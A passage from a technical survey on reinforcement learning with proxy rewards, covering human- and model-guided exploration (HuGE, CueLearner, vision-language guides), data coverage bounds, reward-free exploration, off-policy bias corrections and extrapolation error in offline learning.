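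The weights for the two routes are 0.05 × 0.9 and 0.95 × 0.81, so the new policy takes the short route 5.5% of the time. The uncorrected policy gradient gave the same result earlier. HuGE's relabelling formula has no discount, so it doesn't produce even this small shift towards the shorter route.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the new policy can be worse than the one that collected the data, and that repeating the procedure can make it worse each time. More data or a larger network would not help. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach two goals on a small map but pursued one nine times as often as the other. Relabelled imitation learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal and a poor one to the rare goal, because most of the actions it averaged led to the common goal.

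On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, correcting for the averaging improved the median result by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers made the data-collecting policy take a suboptimal action 95% of the time, and 62% when they restricted the range of goals. Relabelled imitation can therefore look safe on benchmarks with nearly balanced data.

HuGE deliberately returns to high-scoring states far more often than to others, which makes its data unbalanced. This does little harm if those states lie on the way to the goal, because the agent needs the same actions to reach both. Otherwise, the policy can learn actions that lead away from the goal. Torne and colleagues warn of a related problem in their appendix, where they say that too many repeated actions in one state would "bias the policy to get stuck". They end an attempt when the agent stops making progress, and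 remove redundant states from the data.

Relabelled imitation converges to the best policy if the agent pursues only one goal, each round uses fresh data from the latest policy, and every update is exact. In the two-route example with discounting, each round multiplies the odds of the short route by 0.9/0.81, or about 1.11, so the policy would come to prefer the short route after 28 rounds. HuGE doesn't meet these conditions because it pursues many intermediate goals and keeps old data.

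For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second policy π_N to imitate the average behaviour, and dividing by it:

π̃(a | s, g) ∝ [ π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s) ] β(a | s, g)

The method recovers the action values from the ratio and applies them only to the behaviour for g. The convergence proof also requires the learner to discard trajectories that would have been much more or less likely under the goal they are relabelled with. The experiments on the standard tasks do not use this filter.

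*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that imitating successes is widely used in reinforcement learning and in training language models, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the method's convergence.

Replacing imitation with value learning would largely answer the objection to HuGE. Torne and colleagues note that relabelled data can also train an off-policy algorithm, so the human part of the system wouldn't have to change. The algorithm would find the better route only if the data include it and it earns a higher return, for example because of discounting or a penalty for each step.

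When outcomes depend partly on chance, relabelling can bias the learner. If it trains on an action labelled with goal g only when the action led to g, it overestimates the action's chance of reaching g. The same bias arises whenever outcomes determine which data it trains on. The learner can avoid this by choosing the goals for relabelling without using information about where each attempt ended.

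*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses human demonstrations to guide data collection but does not train the final policy to imitate them. The demonstrations determine which states the agent returns to, and a policy that imitates the demonstrations explores from there. The goal-reaching policy learns by reinforcement learning on trajectories generated by a learned model of the environment.

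### Corrections to the agent's actions

HuGE asks people to judge states. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, ask how to improve an action, with answers such as "more to the left". A network φ(s, a) learns to predict these corrections, and the system applies them repeatedly:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

It stops when the change becomes small or after a maximum number of steps. In the navigation task, each correction is about 20 degrees, so a robot heading 60 degrees off course would need about three.

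The system corrects the agent's actions in every second episode until a set number of episodes have passed. All the resulting transitions go into the replay buffer. The final policy learns from them using only the true reward, with double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimated values. CueLearner therefore passes the test too. Because it learns values instead of copying actions, the final policy doesn't learn to imitate a wrong correction that earns nothing.

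Schiavi and colleagues tested CueLearner on two simulated tasks with five seeds. In the first, the agent plays billiards and receives a reward of 1 for each shot that pockets a ball. With 500 to 1,000 corrections, it needed about a third fewer training steps than an unguided agent. Guidance from good-or-bad ratings required five times as many labels for the same speedup.

In the second task, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal 5 to 15 metres away without hitting anything. It earns 10 for arriving and loses 10 for a collision. The unguided agent made little progress, but an agent guided by 350 to 500 corrections learned the task. Guidance from ratings took almost ten times as many labels, while guidance from demonstrations took only 50 to 100. So few were probably enough because walking towards the goal already works well, and a learner can pick that up from a few demonstrations.

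Software supplied the corrections in these comparisons, and for billiards that software was an agent the researchers had already trained on the task. The results therefore measure how much good advice helps, not how well the final policy withstands bad advice. The navigation learner also uses multi-step returns, and the paper does not describe an off-policy correction for them, so the guided actions may affect the value targets.

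In a final experiment, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes. A policy trained in simulation with this guidance then steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

The paper also applies corrections to finished policies. The correction model then acts directly on the robot, and training on the true reward no longer protects against its mistakes. When a sensor was misaligned by 15 degrees, 500 corrections raised the success rate from 72% to 82%. But in an environment very different from the training one, unrestricted corrections lowered the success rate from 68% to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%.

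### Language and vision models as guides

A model that can interpret images or text could guide exploration in place of a person, but most systems use its answers as the reward instead. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model ranks pairs of images by how well they match a task description. RL-VLM-F trains a reward function on these rankings and a policy to maximise that reward. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward function. Both methods use the model for more than guiding exploration, so its mistakes become part of what the final policy learns.

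In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model only to change how a robot explores. The robot's policy takes camera images and a written instruction as input. When the policy fails, the vision-language model examines the attempt and rewrites the instruction. In one case, a simulated arm told to "close the microwave" kept picking up a mug. When the instruction was changed to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same policy closed the door in some attempts, without any change to its weights.

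The reward is 1 if the robot completes the original task and 0 otherwise, whatever instruction it received. A misleading instruction can therefore waste attempts, but it can't make a failed attempt earn a reward. As the policy improves, the system uses the original instruction more often, because the final policy will receive only that instruction.

However, the instruction does enter the training loss as an input. Write p for the rewritten instruction and p₀ for the original. The update uses the ratio

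w = √( π(a | o, p₀) π(a | o, p) ) / π_old(a | o, p)

where o is the robot's observation and π_old is the policy that collected the data. Suppose an action has probability 0.4 under the rewritten instruction and 0.001 under the original. At the start of an update, w is 0.05, while the usual importance sampling ratio for the original instruction would be 0.0025. The larger weight helps the policy learn from successes that it would almost never have found under the original instruction. It also means that the update doesn't exactly follow the gradient of expected success under that instruction. The design keeps the model's judgement out of the reward, but the learner only partly corrects for its effect on the data.

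In the microwave task, the policy went from no observed successes to nearly perfect success during training. On three real-robot tasks, the method tripled the initial policy's average success rate in under an hour. It also needed only half as many attempts as ordinary PPO to surpass PPO's final success rate.

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, separate the two stages further. They ask GPT-4 which of two images from an environment is more interesting, and train a reward function on its answers. An exploring policy maximises

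r_explore = r_interest + β r_uncertainty

The second term is high where several learned predictors disagree about what happens next. The system gives this term more weight once the agent reaches an interesting state, so the agent might first go to a key and then try different actions with it. Meanwhile, a world model learns to predict how the environment responds. Task policies later train with this model on the task's own reward.

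Across ten seeds in a dungeon game, the exploring agent interacted with keys, doors and chests more than an agent that sought only uncertainty. The task policy's reward doesn't include the interest score. But the world model learns to predict that score, so the score can influence the representation that the task policy later uses, much as auxiliary rewards do through the shared layers in SAC-X.

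Like HuGE, other systems use a model's judgement to choose states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of interesting states, returns to one of them and explores from there. In Intelligent Go-Explore, a language model chooses the state, the exploratory actions and what to add to the archive. Because the language model also selects the actions, it does more than guide data collection for a separate learner. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticises Intelligent Go-Explore's notion of a promising state as ill-defined.

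*GoalLadder* (2025) resembles HuGE even more closely, since it uses a vision-language model to compare visited states. But every 5,000 steps, the highest-rated state becomes the agent's new target. The ratings therefore determine what the agent should finally achieve, and a wrong rating can train it to reach the wrong state, whereas HuGE is given its goal in advance and uses scores only to choose intermediate stops.

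A model's advice can affect more than exploration even when it is kept out of the reward. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) give the agent a language model's suggested action as part of its observation. The agent can use the true reward to learn when to ignore the suggestion. On the hardest of three tasks, the final success rate rose by a relative 71%. But the trained policy still takes the advice as an input, so later changes in the advice could alter its behaviour.

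The advice also has to suit the environment. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that models without task-specific training may propose inconsistent or inappropriate goals. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on preferences between goals in Craftax-Classic, a survival game where agents gather resources and make tools. An agent guided by this model found diamonds earlier than agents using the best existing methods.

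## States and actions the proxy never leads to

If the collecting policy never enters some part of the environment, the final policy cannot learn what that part is worth, however accurate the true reward is. It helps to separate this loss from ordinary learning errors. Write π\* for an optimal policy under the true reward and π̂ for the final policy. Write π_D for the best policy that the data support, which means that the data contain every action it takes in every state it reaches. Then

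J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π\*) − J(π_D) ] + [ J(π_D) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the return lost because of missing data. The second comes from mistakes about states and actions that are in the data. The second can be negative if the final policy happens to take a good action that is not in the data.

More data of the same kind mainly reduces the second bracket. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that shows this for learning from human preferences. The theorem bounds the gap J(π) − J(π̂) for any comparison policy π. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it for a policy that the data cover. It grows as the data cover π less well, and has no limit as coverage approaches zero.

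### Missing an action altogether

In the two-route example, the collecting policy takes the short route in 5% of episodes. The chance that it never takes this route in n episodes is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 episodes and 1% after 90. Only the robot's choices are random in this example, so a learner that keeps replaying a single attempt will eventually value the short route at 0.9.

If the robot never tries the short route, its estimate of that route's value stays at 0, so the final policy takes the long route and earns 0.81 instead of 0.9. The first bracket is then 0.09 and the second is 0, so the proxy caused the entire loss even though it was never part of the final policy's objective.

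Raising the initial estimates doesn't solve this. If every estimate starts at 1, the final policy will prefer the untried route, but it would also prefer an untried route that led nowhere. High initial estimates are useful when the final policy also acts during data collection, so that they can be tested.

A collecting policy that learns from a proxy also tends to become more consistent as it learns. Suppose the chance of taking the short route starts at 5% and falls by a twentieth of its current value after each episode. Over an endless run, the expected number of attempts is only 1, and there is a 36% chance that the robot never takes the short route at all, so adding more episodes no longer helps. This can also happen without a proxy when the starting data are narrow. In the wall example of Mark and colleagues, a learner without a bonus stayed close to its demonstrations.

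### Long sequences of unlikely actions

Many systems make the collecting policy act at random some of the time. This works well if the robot has to depart from the proxy once, but very badly if it has to do so many times in a row. If a task requires ten specific steps, and the robot takes each with probability 0.05 because the proxy favours a different action, it will complete all ten with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in 10¹³ attempts. The 36 simulated arms of Riedmiller and colleagues, at 18 seconds per episode, would need about 160,000 years to make that many attempts.

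An agent choosing at random between two actions at each step would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, so the misleading proxy has made success ten billion times rarer than it would be under random choice. Random choice isn't a good method either, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner of an environment, as Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*.

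The agent could do much better by returning to the furthest correct state and continuing from there. Each step would then take 20 attempts on average, and the whole sequence about 200. This is the advantage of systems such as HuGE, which send the agent back to promising states. However, the agent needs a way to identify the right state, and a misleading proxy would lead it back to a different one.

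### Misleading and noisy proxies

Whether a proxy's errors are consistent matters more than how many there are. For example, suppose a robot has to choose the right one of two ways at each of ten junctions in a row. It follows the proxy 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so it takes the way the proxy favours with probability 0.95. The table gives the average number of attempts per success.

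| Proxy | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| Right at every junction | 1.7 |
| Wrong at one junction, always the same one | 32 |
| Wrong at 30% of junctions, chosen afresh on each attempt | 47 |
| Wrong at two junctions, always the same two | 600 |
| No proxy | 1,024 |
| Wrong at three junctions, always the same three | 11,500 |
| Wrong at every junction | 10¹³ |

The noisy proxy and the one with three fixed errors are wrong equally often, but the fixed errors make success about 240 times rarer. With fresh noise, the robot takes the right way at any junction 68% of the time, so every attempt has a reasonable chance, whereas fixed errors mean it has to go against the proxy at the same three junctions on every attempt. A proxy with one or two fixed errors is still better than no proxy, because it helps at the other junctions.

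If a system trains a network on a small set of noisy labels, the network repeats the same errors until new labels correct them. As Torne and colleagues note, the random draw in HuGE limits the harm from these errors but slows exploration.

Every visited state keeps some chance of selection, even if people consistently prefer a dead end. For exploration, this supports the claim by Torne and colleagues that wrong feedback only slows learning. But the claim holds only if random actions can eventually lead from the visited states to every state the task needs, and a training run with a fixed budget may end before they do.

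### How coverage enters the error bounds

So far, the data have either contained an action or not. In practice coverage is a matter of degree, and a pair of state and action that makes up a millionth of the data is hardly better than a missing one. Theorists measure this with the concentrability coefficient. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a number C such that

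ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C  for every state s and action a

Here μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data, and ν(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at a given time step. The condition must hold for every policy and every time step. If ν(s, a) is 0.5 for some policy and time step, and μ(s, a) is 0.001, then C is at least 0.5/0.001 = 500.

In the two-route example, the short route makes up about 1.7% of transitions, while a policy that always takes it does so with probability 1 at the first step, so C is 59. C would be 5 if the robot took each route half the time, and infinite if it never took the short route.

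Chen and Jiang use C to bound the error in the learned values. Let f be the estimated action values, Q\* the optimal ones, and Tf the average one-step targets r + γ max f(s′, a′) computed from f. Then

√E_ν[ (f − Q\*)² ] ≤ ( √C / (1 − γ) ) · √E_μ[ (f − Tf)² ]

The right-hand side measures how far the estimates are from their own targets, averaged over the data, and the left-hand side measures how far they are from the truth, averaged over the pairs that a policy would visit. The factor √C appears because ν(s, a) is at most C times μ(s, a) for every pair, so the mean squared error under ν is at most C times that under μ, and taking the square root turns C into √C. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which arises because an error in one estimate passes into the targets of earlier ones.

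With C = 500, the first factor is about 22. If γ = 0.9 and the typical gap between estimate and target is 0.001, the error in the values can be as large as 22 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.22. The loss from acting on these values can be up to 2/(1 − γ) = 20 times this error, or about 4.5. If no return exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing. With C = 5, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 0.45.

Chen and Jiang apply the same argument round by round to fitted Q-iteration, an approximate form of value iteration that repeatedly fits a function to targets computed from its previous estimate, using stored data. Their bound on the number of transitions needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C, so it calls for 100 times as much data when C = 500 as when C = 5.

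These are worst cases, in which all the error falls on the pairs that appear least often in the data. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gets a smaller coefficient by averaging the squared ratios over the data instead of taking the largest ratio. If the policy spends half its time on the pair that makes up 0.001 of the data and the rest on well-covered pairs, the average is about 250, while the largest ratio is 500. The paper also compares the data with the policy's visits over a whole run instead of at each time step, and describes this as the more significant improvement.

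### Environments that are hard or easy to cover

In some environments, C is large whatever proxy is used. Chen and Jiang construct a tree-shaped environment where each action leads down one branch and only the final positions give rewards. One of these positions is slightly better than the others. With two actions and 20 levels there are about a million final positions, so any dataset must give at least one of them a share of a millionth or less. A policy that always goes to that position makes C at least a million. Chen and Jiang prove that no method can learn efficiently in such environments, even with the best possible data distribution.

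The proof assumes that nothing indicates where the better position is. A proxy that points down the right branches would remove most of the difficulty, since the data would then need to cover only one path. A good proxy therefore helps most in this situation, but a misleading one is also hardest to correct here, because random actions are very unlikely to find the right path.

Other environments are easier to cover than they look. A robot with a camera may receive millions of images while moving among only 100 positions. Chen and Jiang show that when each image depends only on the current hidden position, some distribution of data has a C no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions. With four actions, that is 400, however many images there are. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) also point out, in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, that noisier transitions lower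 a simple version of the coefficient. When chance largely determines where the agent goes, the collecting policy has less effect on which states it misses.

### A good guide can still miss the best policy

A collecting policy may earn almost the best true return and still provide no data on the best policy. If the robot always takes the long route, it earns 90% of the optimal return but never sees the short route. In a similar example from Huang and colleagues, there is a single decision, where one action earns R and the others earn R − 2ε. A policy that always takes one of the others loses only 2ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but its data never include the best action.

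They then show that this cannot happen in the same way when the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. Their setting is the training of language models on human preferences, where people's judgements are expensive. Cheaper reward models, such as one built for another language, serve as proxies. The objective is

J_β(π) = E[ r(s, a) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where s is a prompt, a is a response, r is the true reward implied by human preferences, and π_ref is the model before this training. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy keeps the probability of every response within a factor of exp(R/β) of its probability under π_ref. The learner can therefore rule out any policy that almost never produces some response that π_ref produces.

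Among the policies that remain, a high true value implies good coverage. With π\* now as the best policy for the penalised objective, Huang and colleagues prove that

Cov ≤ 1 + κ( exp(2R/β) ) · [ J_β(π\*) − J_β(π) ] / β,  with κ(x) = (x − 1)² / (x − 1 − log x)

Cov is the average of π\*(a | s)/π(a | s) over responses from π\*, so a value of 1 means that the collecting policy π covers π\* perfectly. The result suggests that a system with several proxies of unknown quality can train a policy on each, estimate how well each policy does on the true reward, and collect data with the best policy.

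The guarantee depends heavily on β. If R = 1 and the collecting policy falls 0.1 short of the optimum, Cov is at most about 1.9 with β = 1, but the bound rises to about 485 million with β = 0.1. A stronger penalty therefore gives a tighter bound on Cov. However, the data cover the best policy for the penalised objective, and that policy may earn less of the true reward than the best policy without a penalty.

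### Exploring for every possible reward

An agent can collect data that would suffice for any reward, instead of relying on a proxy. Jin and colleagues call this reward-free exploration. In the first phase, the agent explores without any reward from the task. In the second, it receives a reward function, which even an adversary may choose, and has to find a good policy from the stored data alone.

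Their method is for environments with a finite list of states, S in number, with A actions and episodes of H steps. It works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent temporarily receives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An existing learning algorithm uses this reward to find policies that reach the state.
2. The agent alters these policies so that they choose an action uniformly at random once they reach their target state.
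3. It then repeatedly picks one of all these policies at random, runs it for an episode and stores the result.
4. When the true reward arrives, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from counts in the stored data and computes a policy by value iteration or a similar method.

The temporary rewards are a kind of proxy, but every state has one, so whether the agent explores a state doesn't depend on a designer guessing that it matters. The ten-step sequence would no longer be a problem, because the agent would be trained to reach each state along it.

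Some states are too hard to reach under any policy because the environment rarely leads to them. The method ignores a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with a probability of at least δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the return that the final policy may lose. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so an episode that reaches an ignored state loses at most H in return. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, so ignoring these states reduces the expected return by less than SH × δ × H = ε/2, half the allowed loss.

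For all other states, Jin and colleagues prove that no policy visits a state and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as that pair appears in the data. With 100 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 20 steps (H), this limit is 16,000. The limit is large, but it holds for every policy and therefore for every reward.

The number of episodes that the first phase requires is at most

c · [ H⁵S²A ι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ ι³ / ε ],  with ι = log( SAH / (pε) )

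where c is a constant and p is the allowed probability of failure. Jin and colleagues treat the second term as minor, which is correct when ε is extremely small. Ignoring the logarithms, the second term is larger unless ε is below about 1/(S²H²). With 100 states and 20 steps, that is one part in four million. The theorem therefore shows how the cost grows as the required accuracy increases, but it does not give a usable budget for a moderate accuracy.

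Covering every state and action takes more episodes than learning a policy for one known reward, and better algorithms cannot fully remove the difference. Learning for a known reward takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. For example, in a state where each action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probability, an agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average reward of each action, but an agent whose reward will be chosen later has to estimate nearly all of the probabilities accurately.

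A novelty bonus can provide similar coverage. Jin and colleagues analyse one that gives a reward of 1 in states the agent has not yet visited often enough and 0 elsewhere. It eventually covers every state, but its guarantee requires far more episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) lowers the number of episodes needed by directly reducing the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward, without learning to reach one state at a time.

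The designs considered here have only one true reward, even if the agent rarely observes it, so they don't need coverage for every possible reward. Jin and colleagues left open whether preparing for a reward that is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration would take less exploration. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues replaces the extra factor S with log N when the final reward is one of N possible functions. For a thousand candidate rewards, log N is about 7. The need for extra exploration may also depend on treating every state separately, since *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that learning without a reward is no harder than learning with one in environments with a linear structure.

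A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many possible states, so it cannot visit them all. Mark and colleagues found that typical interaction budgets are often too small to explore the state space sufficiently even with a novelty bonus, which is why a proxy remains attractive.

A designer can limit the harm from a wrong choice by splitting the episodes between proxy-guided and reward-free exploration. If a tenth of the episodes are reward-free, every state-action pair's share of the data is at least a tenth of what reward-free exploration alone would give it. The coefficient is then at most ten times what it would be with reward-free exploration alone, however misleading the proxy is. In the example with 100 states, the upper bound rises from 16,000 to 160,000. If the proxy is good, the designer loses only a tenth of the guided data.

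## Bias that remains where data exist

The proxy can reduce the final policy's true return even if the data contain every state and action that a good policy needs and every stored reward is correct. This loss belongs to the second bracket of the decomposition, J(π_D) − J(π̂). It occurs because the proxy influences how often each state appears in the data and which of the final policy's mistakes the data can correct.

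### How often each state appears

Suppose a robot meets two states, which it distinguishes by a number x that is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. It can go or stay. Going earns a true reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and staying always earns 0. The learner estimates the value of going as

Q(go, x) = w·x

and the robot goes whenever this is above zero. Since x is positive in both states, the robot either always goes or always stays, depending on the sign of w.

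The learner chooses w by least squares, which minimises the squared error averaged over the data. If state 1 makes up a share p of the data, the solution is

w = [ p·1·1 + (1 − p)·2·(−1) ] / [ p·1² + (1 − p)·2² ] = (3p − 2) / (4 − 3p)

In the task itself, the robot is in state 1 80% of the time. Data with the same mix of states give w = 0.25, so the robot always goes and gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a proxy rewards being in state 2, and the policy collecting the data spends half its time in each state, then w = −0.2, so the robot always stays and gets 0. Both datasets contain both states and only true rewards. Collecting more data with the proxy-guided policy would only bring w closer to −0.2.

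Reweighting the errors corrects this bias. The learner multiplies each squared error by a weight equal to the state's share in the task divided by its share in the data. The weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for state 1 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for state 2. With these weights, the solution is 0.25 again.

| Data and model | w | What the robot does | Average reward in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mix | 0.25 | Always goes | 0.6 |
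| 50/50 mix | −0.2 | Always stays | 0 |
| 50/50 mix, reweighted | 0.25 | Always goes | 0.6 |
| Any mix, model w·x + b | −2 (with b = 3) | Goes only in state 1 | 0.8 |

Reweighting requires much more data when the data's mix of states differs greatly from the task's. If state 1 made up only 1% of the data, each of its transitions would get a weight of 80, and 1,000 transitions with noisy rewards would be about as informative as 16 from the task itself. Reweighting also doesn't guarantee the best policy, because the learner minimises prediction error rather than maximising reward. If the task had a 60/40 mix, going would earn 0.2 on average, but least squares on data with exactly that mix gives w = −0.09, so the robot stays.

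Adding a constant b, as in the last row of the table, removes the bias more thoroughly because the model can then fit both states exactly, whatever the mix. The bias arises only when the mix is skewed and the model can't fit all the states at once. In tasks with many steps, a skewed mix can also make learning unstable, because errors in one estimate enter the targets for others. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, note that Q-learning may diverge even with a linear model.

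### The collecting policy's states in the objective

Degris, White and Sutton avoid this problem with what they describe as the first actor-critic algorithm for off-policy data. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy (the actor) with the help of value estimates (the critic). Their objective is

J_μ(π) = Σ d_μ(s) V(s),  summed over all states s

where V(s) is the final policy's expected true return from s, and d_μ(s) is the long-run share of time that the collecting policy μ spends in s. The proxy reward is absent from V, but it influences d_μ. It therefore affects which states count most when the final policy has to compromise.

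*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) calls this the excursions objective. It makes sense for a policy that will take over partway through the collecting policy's behaviour, as the intentions in SAC-X do, but less so for a final policy that will run alone from the task's usual starting states.

The algorithm also follows this objective only approximately. The exact gradient is

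∇J_μ = Σ d_μ(s) Σ [ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s) + π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) ],  summed over states s and actions a

The second term accounts for how changing the policy in later states changes the value of earlier actions. Degris and colleagues drop it because it is hard to estimate. They originally justified this with a theorem for general policies, but later published a correction that limits the result to policies with separate parameters for each state.

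*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. From the start state, going left leads to state L and going right leads to state R. Going left in L earns 2, going right in R earns 1, and all other moves earn nothing. The policy receives the same input in L and R, so it must act the same way in both. Always going left earns 2 per episode, and always going right earns 1.

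The collecting policy goes right 75% of the time, so L makes up 12.5% of its visits and R 37.5%. The approximate gradient weights going left by 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 and going right by 0.375 × 1 = 0.375, so it pushes the policy toward going right. Once the policy goes right in L, reaching L is worth nothing, so the policy learns to go right at the start too. In the experiments, this happened even when the policy initially went left 90% of the time and the algorithm knew the exact values.

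The remedy is to replace d_μ(s) with an emphatic weighting m(s), which also counts how much other states depend on s:

m(s′) = d_μ(s′) i(s′) + γ Σ m(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),  summed over s and a

P is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The interest i(s) is a number that the designer chooses to say how much the return from s matters. Imani and colleagues prove that

∇J_μ = Σ m(s) Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

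is the exact gradient, when the objective also includes the interest. In the example, with i = 1 everywhere, no discounting and a policy that goes left 90% of the time, m is 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575 for L and 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425 for R. The comparison is now 1.15 against 0.425, and the policy learns to go left.

A designer can also set the interest to zero for all but the starting states. The objective is then the expected return from the start, and m(s) is proportional to how often the final policy would visit s, with later visits discounted. The collecting policy's state distribution no longer affects the objective, so this correction removes, at least in principle, the influence the proxy had through state weighting.

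Estimating m is difficult in practice. The original method keeps a running number F along each trajectory and multiplies each policy update by it:

Fₜ = γ ρₜ₋₁ Fₜ₋₁ + i(sₜ),  with ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

F contains a product of importance sampling ratios, so it can vary enormously when the two policies differ. Some of those ratios come from older versions of the final policy. In a longer example with eleven states, Imani and colleagues got clearly worse results with estimated weightings than with exact ones. In an example with continuous actions, the estimated weightings did no better than an uncorrected method. Mixing the two weightings reduces the noise, and in the three-state example an equal mix still led to the best policy.

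Graves and colleagues later trained a separate function to estimate m directly. The algorithm corrected with this estimate performed as well as or better than the uncorrected one in every environment they tested, including one with images. They also explain why the uncorrected algorithm often works well. If the policy can reach a point where no change would improve it in any single state, the gradient is zero there under any weighting. A large network may come close to such a point, though the weighting can still affect how fast it learns.

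A larger network doesn't help in the three-state example, because it receives the same input in L and R. A proxy can therefore still cause this kind of bias in a robot whose sensors don't distinguish between situations that need different actions. Giving the policy a memory might remove the bias in the example, since the policy could use its previous action to distinguish L from R.

### Why the maximum picks untried actions

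The data may contain every action that a good policy takes but few of the bad alternatives. A policy that consistently follows a proxy collects such data even if the proxy is right. The learner's target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), nevertheless uses the highest estimate among all actions in the next state, including untried actions, whose values a neural network extrapolates from other states and actions.

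Suppose a state has ten actions. The data contain only the best one, which is worth 0.8, and the network estimates its value correctly. The other nine are each worth 0.5, and the network's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. There is a 79% chance that at least one of these nine estimates exceeds 0.8, and the highest of them averages about 0.95. Although the errors average zero, taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high, so the final policy often chooses an action worth 0.5.

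The error also spreads to states with good data, because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state. If the maximum adds 0.1 at every step of a long task, the total overestimate approaches 10 at γ = 0.99. A well-covered action can therefore look attractive only because it leads to a state where extrapolation error inflates the value of another action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained DDPG agents on data from the complete training run of another DDPG agent with a lot of random noise in its actions, from one that was learning at the same time, or from a fully trained expert. In all three cases, the agent that only received data did much worse than the agent that collected them, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.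 With the expert's data, the learner did worse because it soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The relevant data may be absent, a finite sample may misrepresent where an action leads, or the loss may give little weight to the actions that the final policy prefers. Reweighting the loss can address the third cause, but it can't help with actions that never occur in the data, because they contribute no terms to the loss.

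Their remedy is batch-constrained learning, a form of pessimistic learning. A generative model learns which actions are typical of the data in each state and proposes candidates. A second network can adjust these slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and no randomness, a tabular version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapts the method to Atari games, using data collected by a single policy. The adapted method beat the other algorithms tested, which generally did worse than both that policy and a standard agent that collected its own data.

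Such a rule can work against a good action that a bad proxy has made rare, as can IQL's cautious value estimates and the divergence penalty of Schäfer and colleagues. In the two-route example, a rule that excludes any action below 10% would remove the short route. But omitting pessimism can be worse. Mark and colleagues saw value estimates explode when they retrained with an ordinary algorithm.

The rule should be stricter when untried actions are often overrated and looser when good actions are often rare in the data, but the designer usually doesn't know how often either happens. A looser rule becomes safer when the policy collecting the data tries more of the alternatives, because their values are then estimated from experience.

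### Learning without testing one's own choices

Extrapolation error persists when the final policy takes no part in data collection, because it never tries the actions it overrates.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) measured the consequences in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an experiment they call tandem learning. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its replay buffer as usual. A passive agent has the same network architecture and algorithm, double DQN, but different initial weights. It trains on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and plays only when the researchers evaluate it.

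Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but differed more for other actions. In about twelve games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

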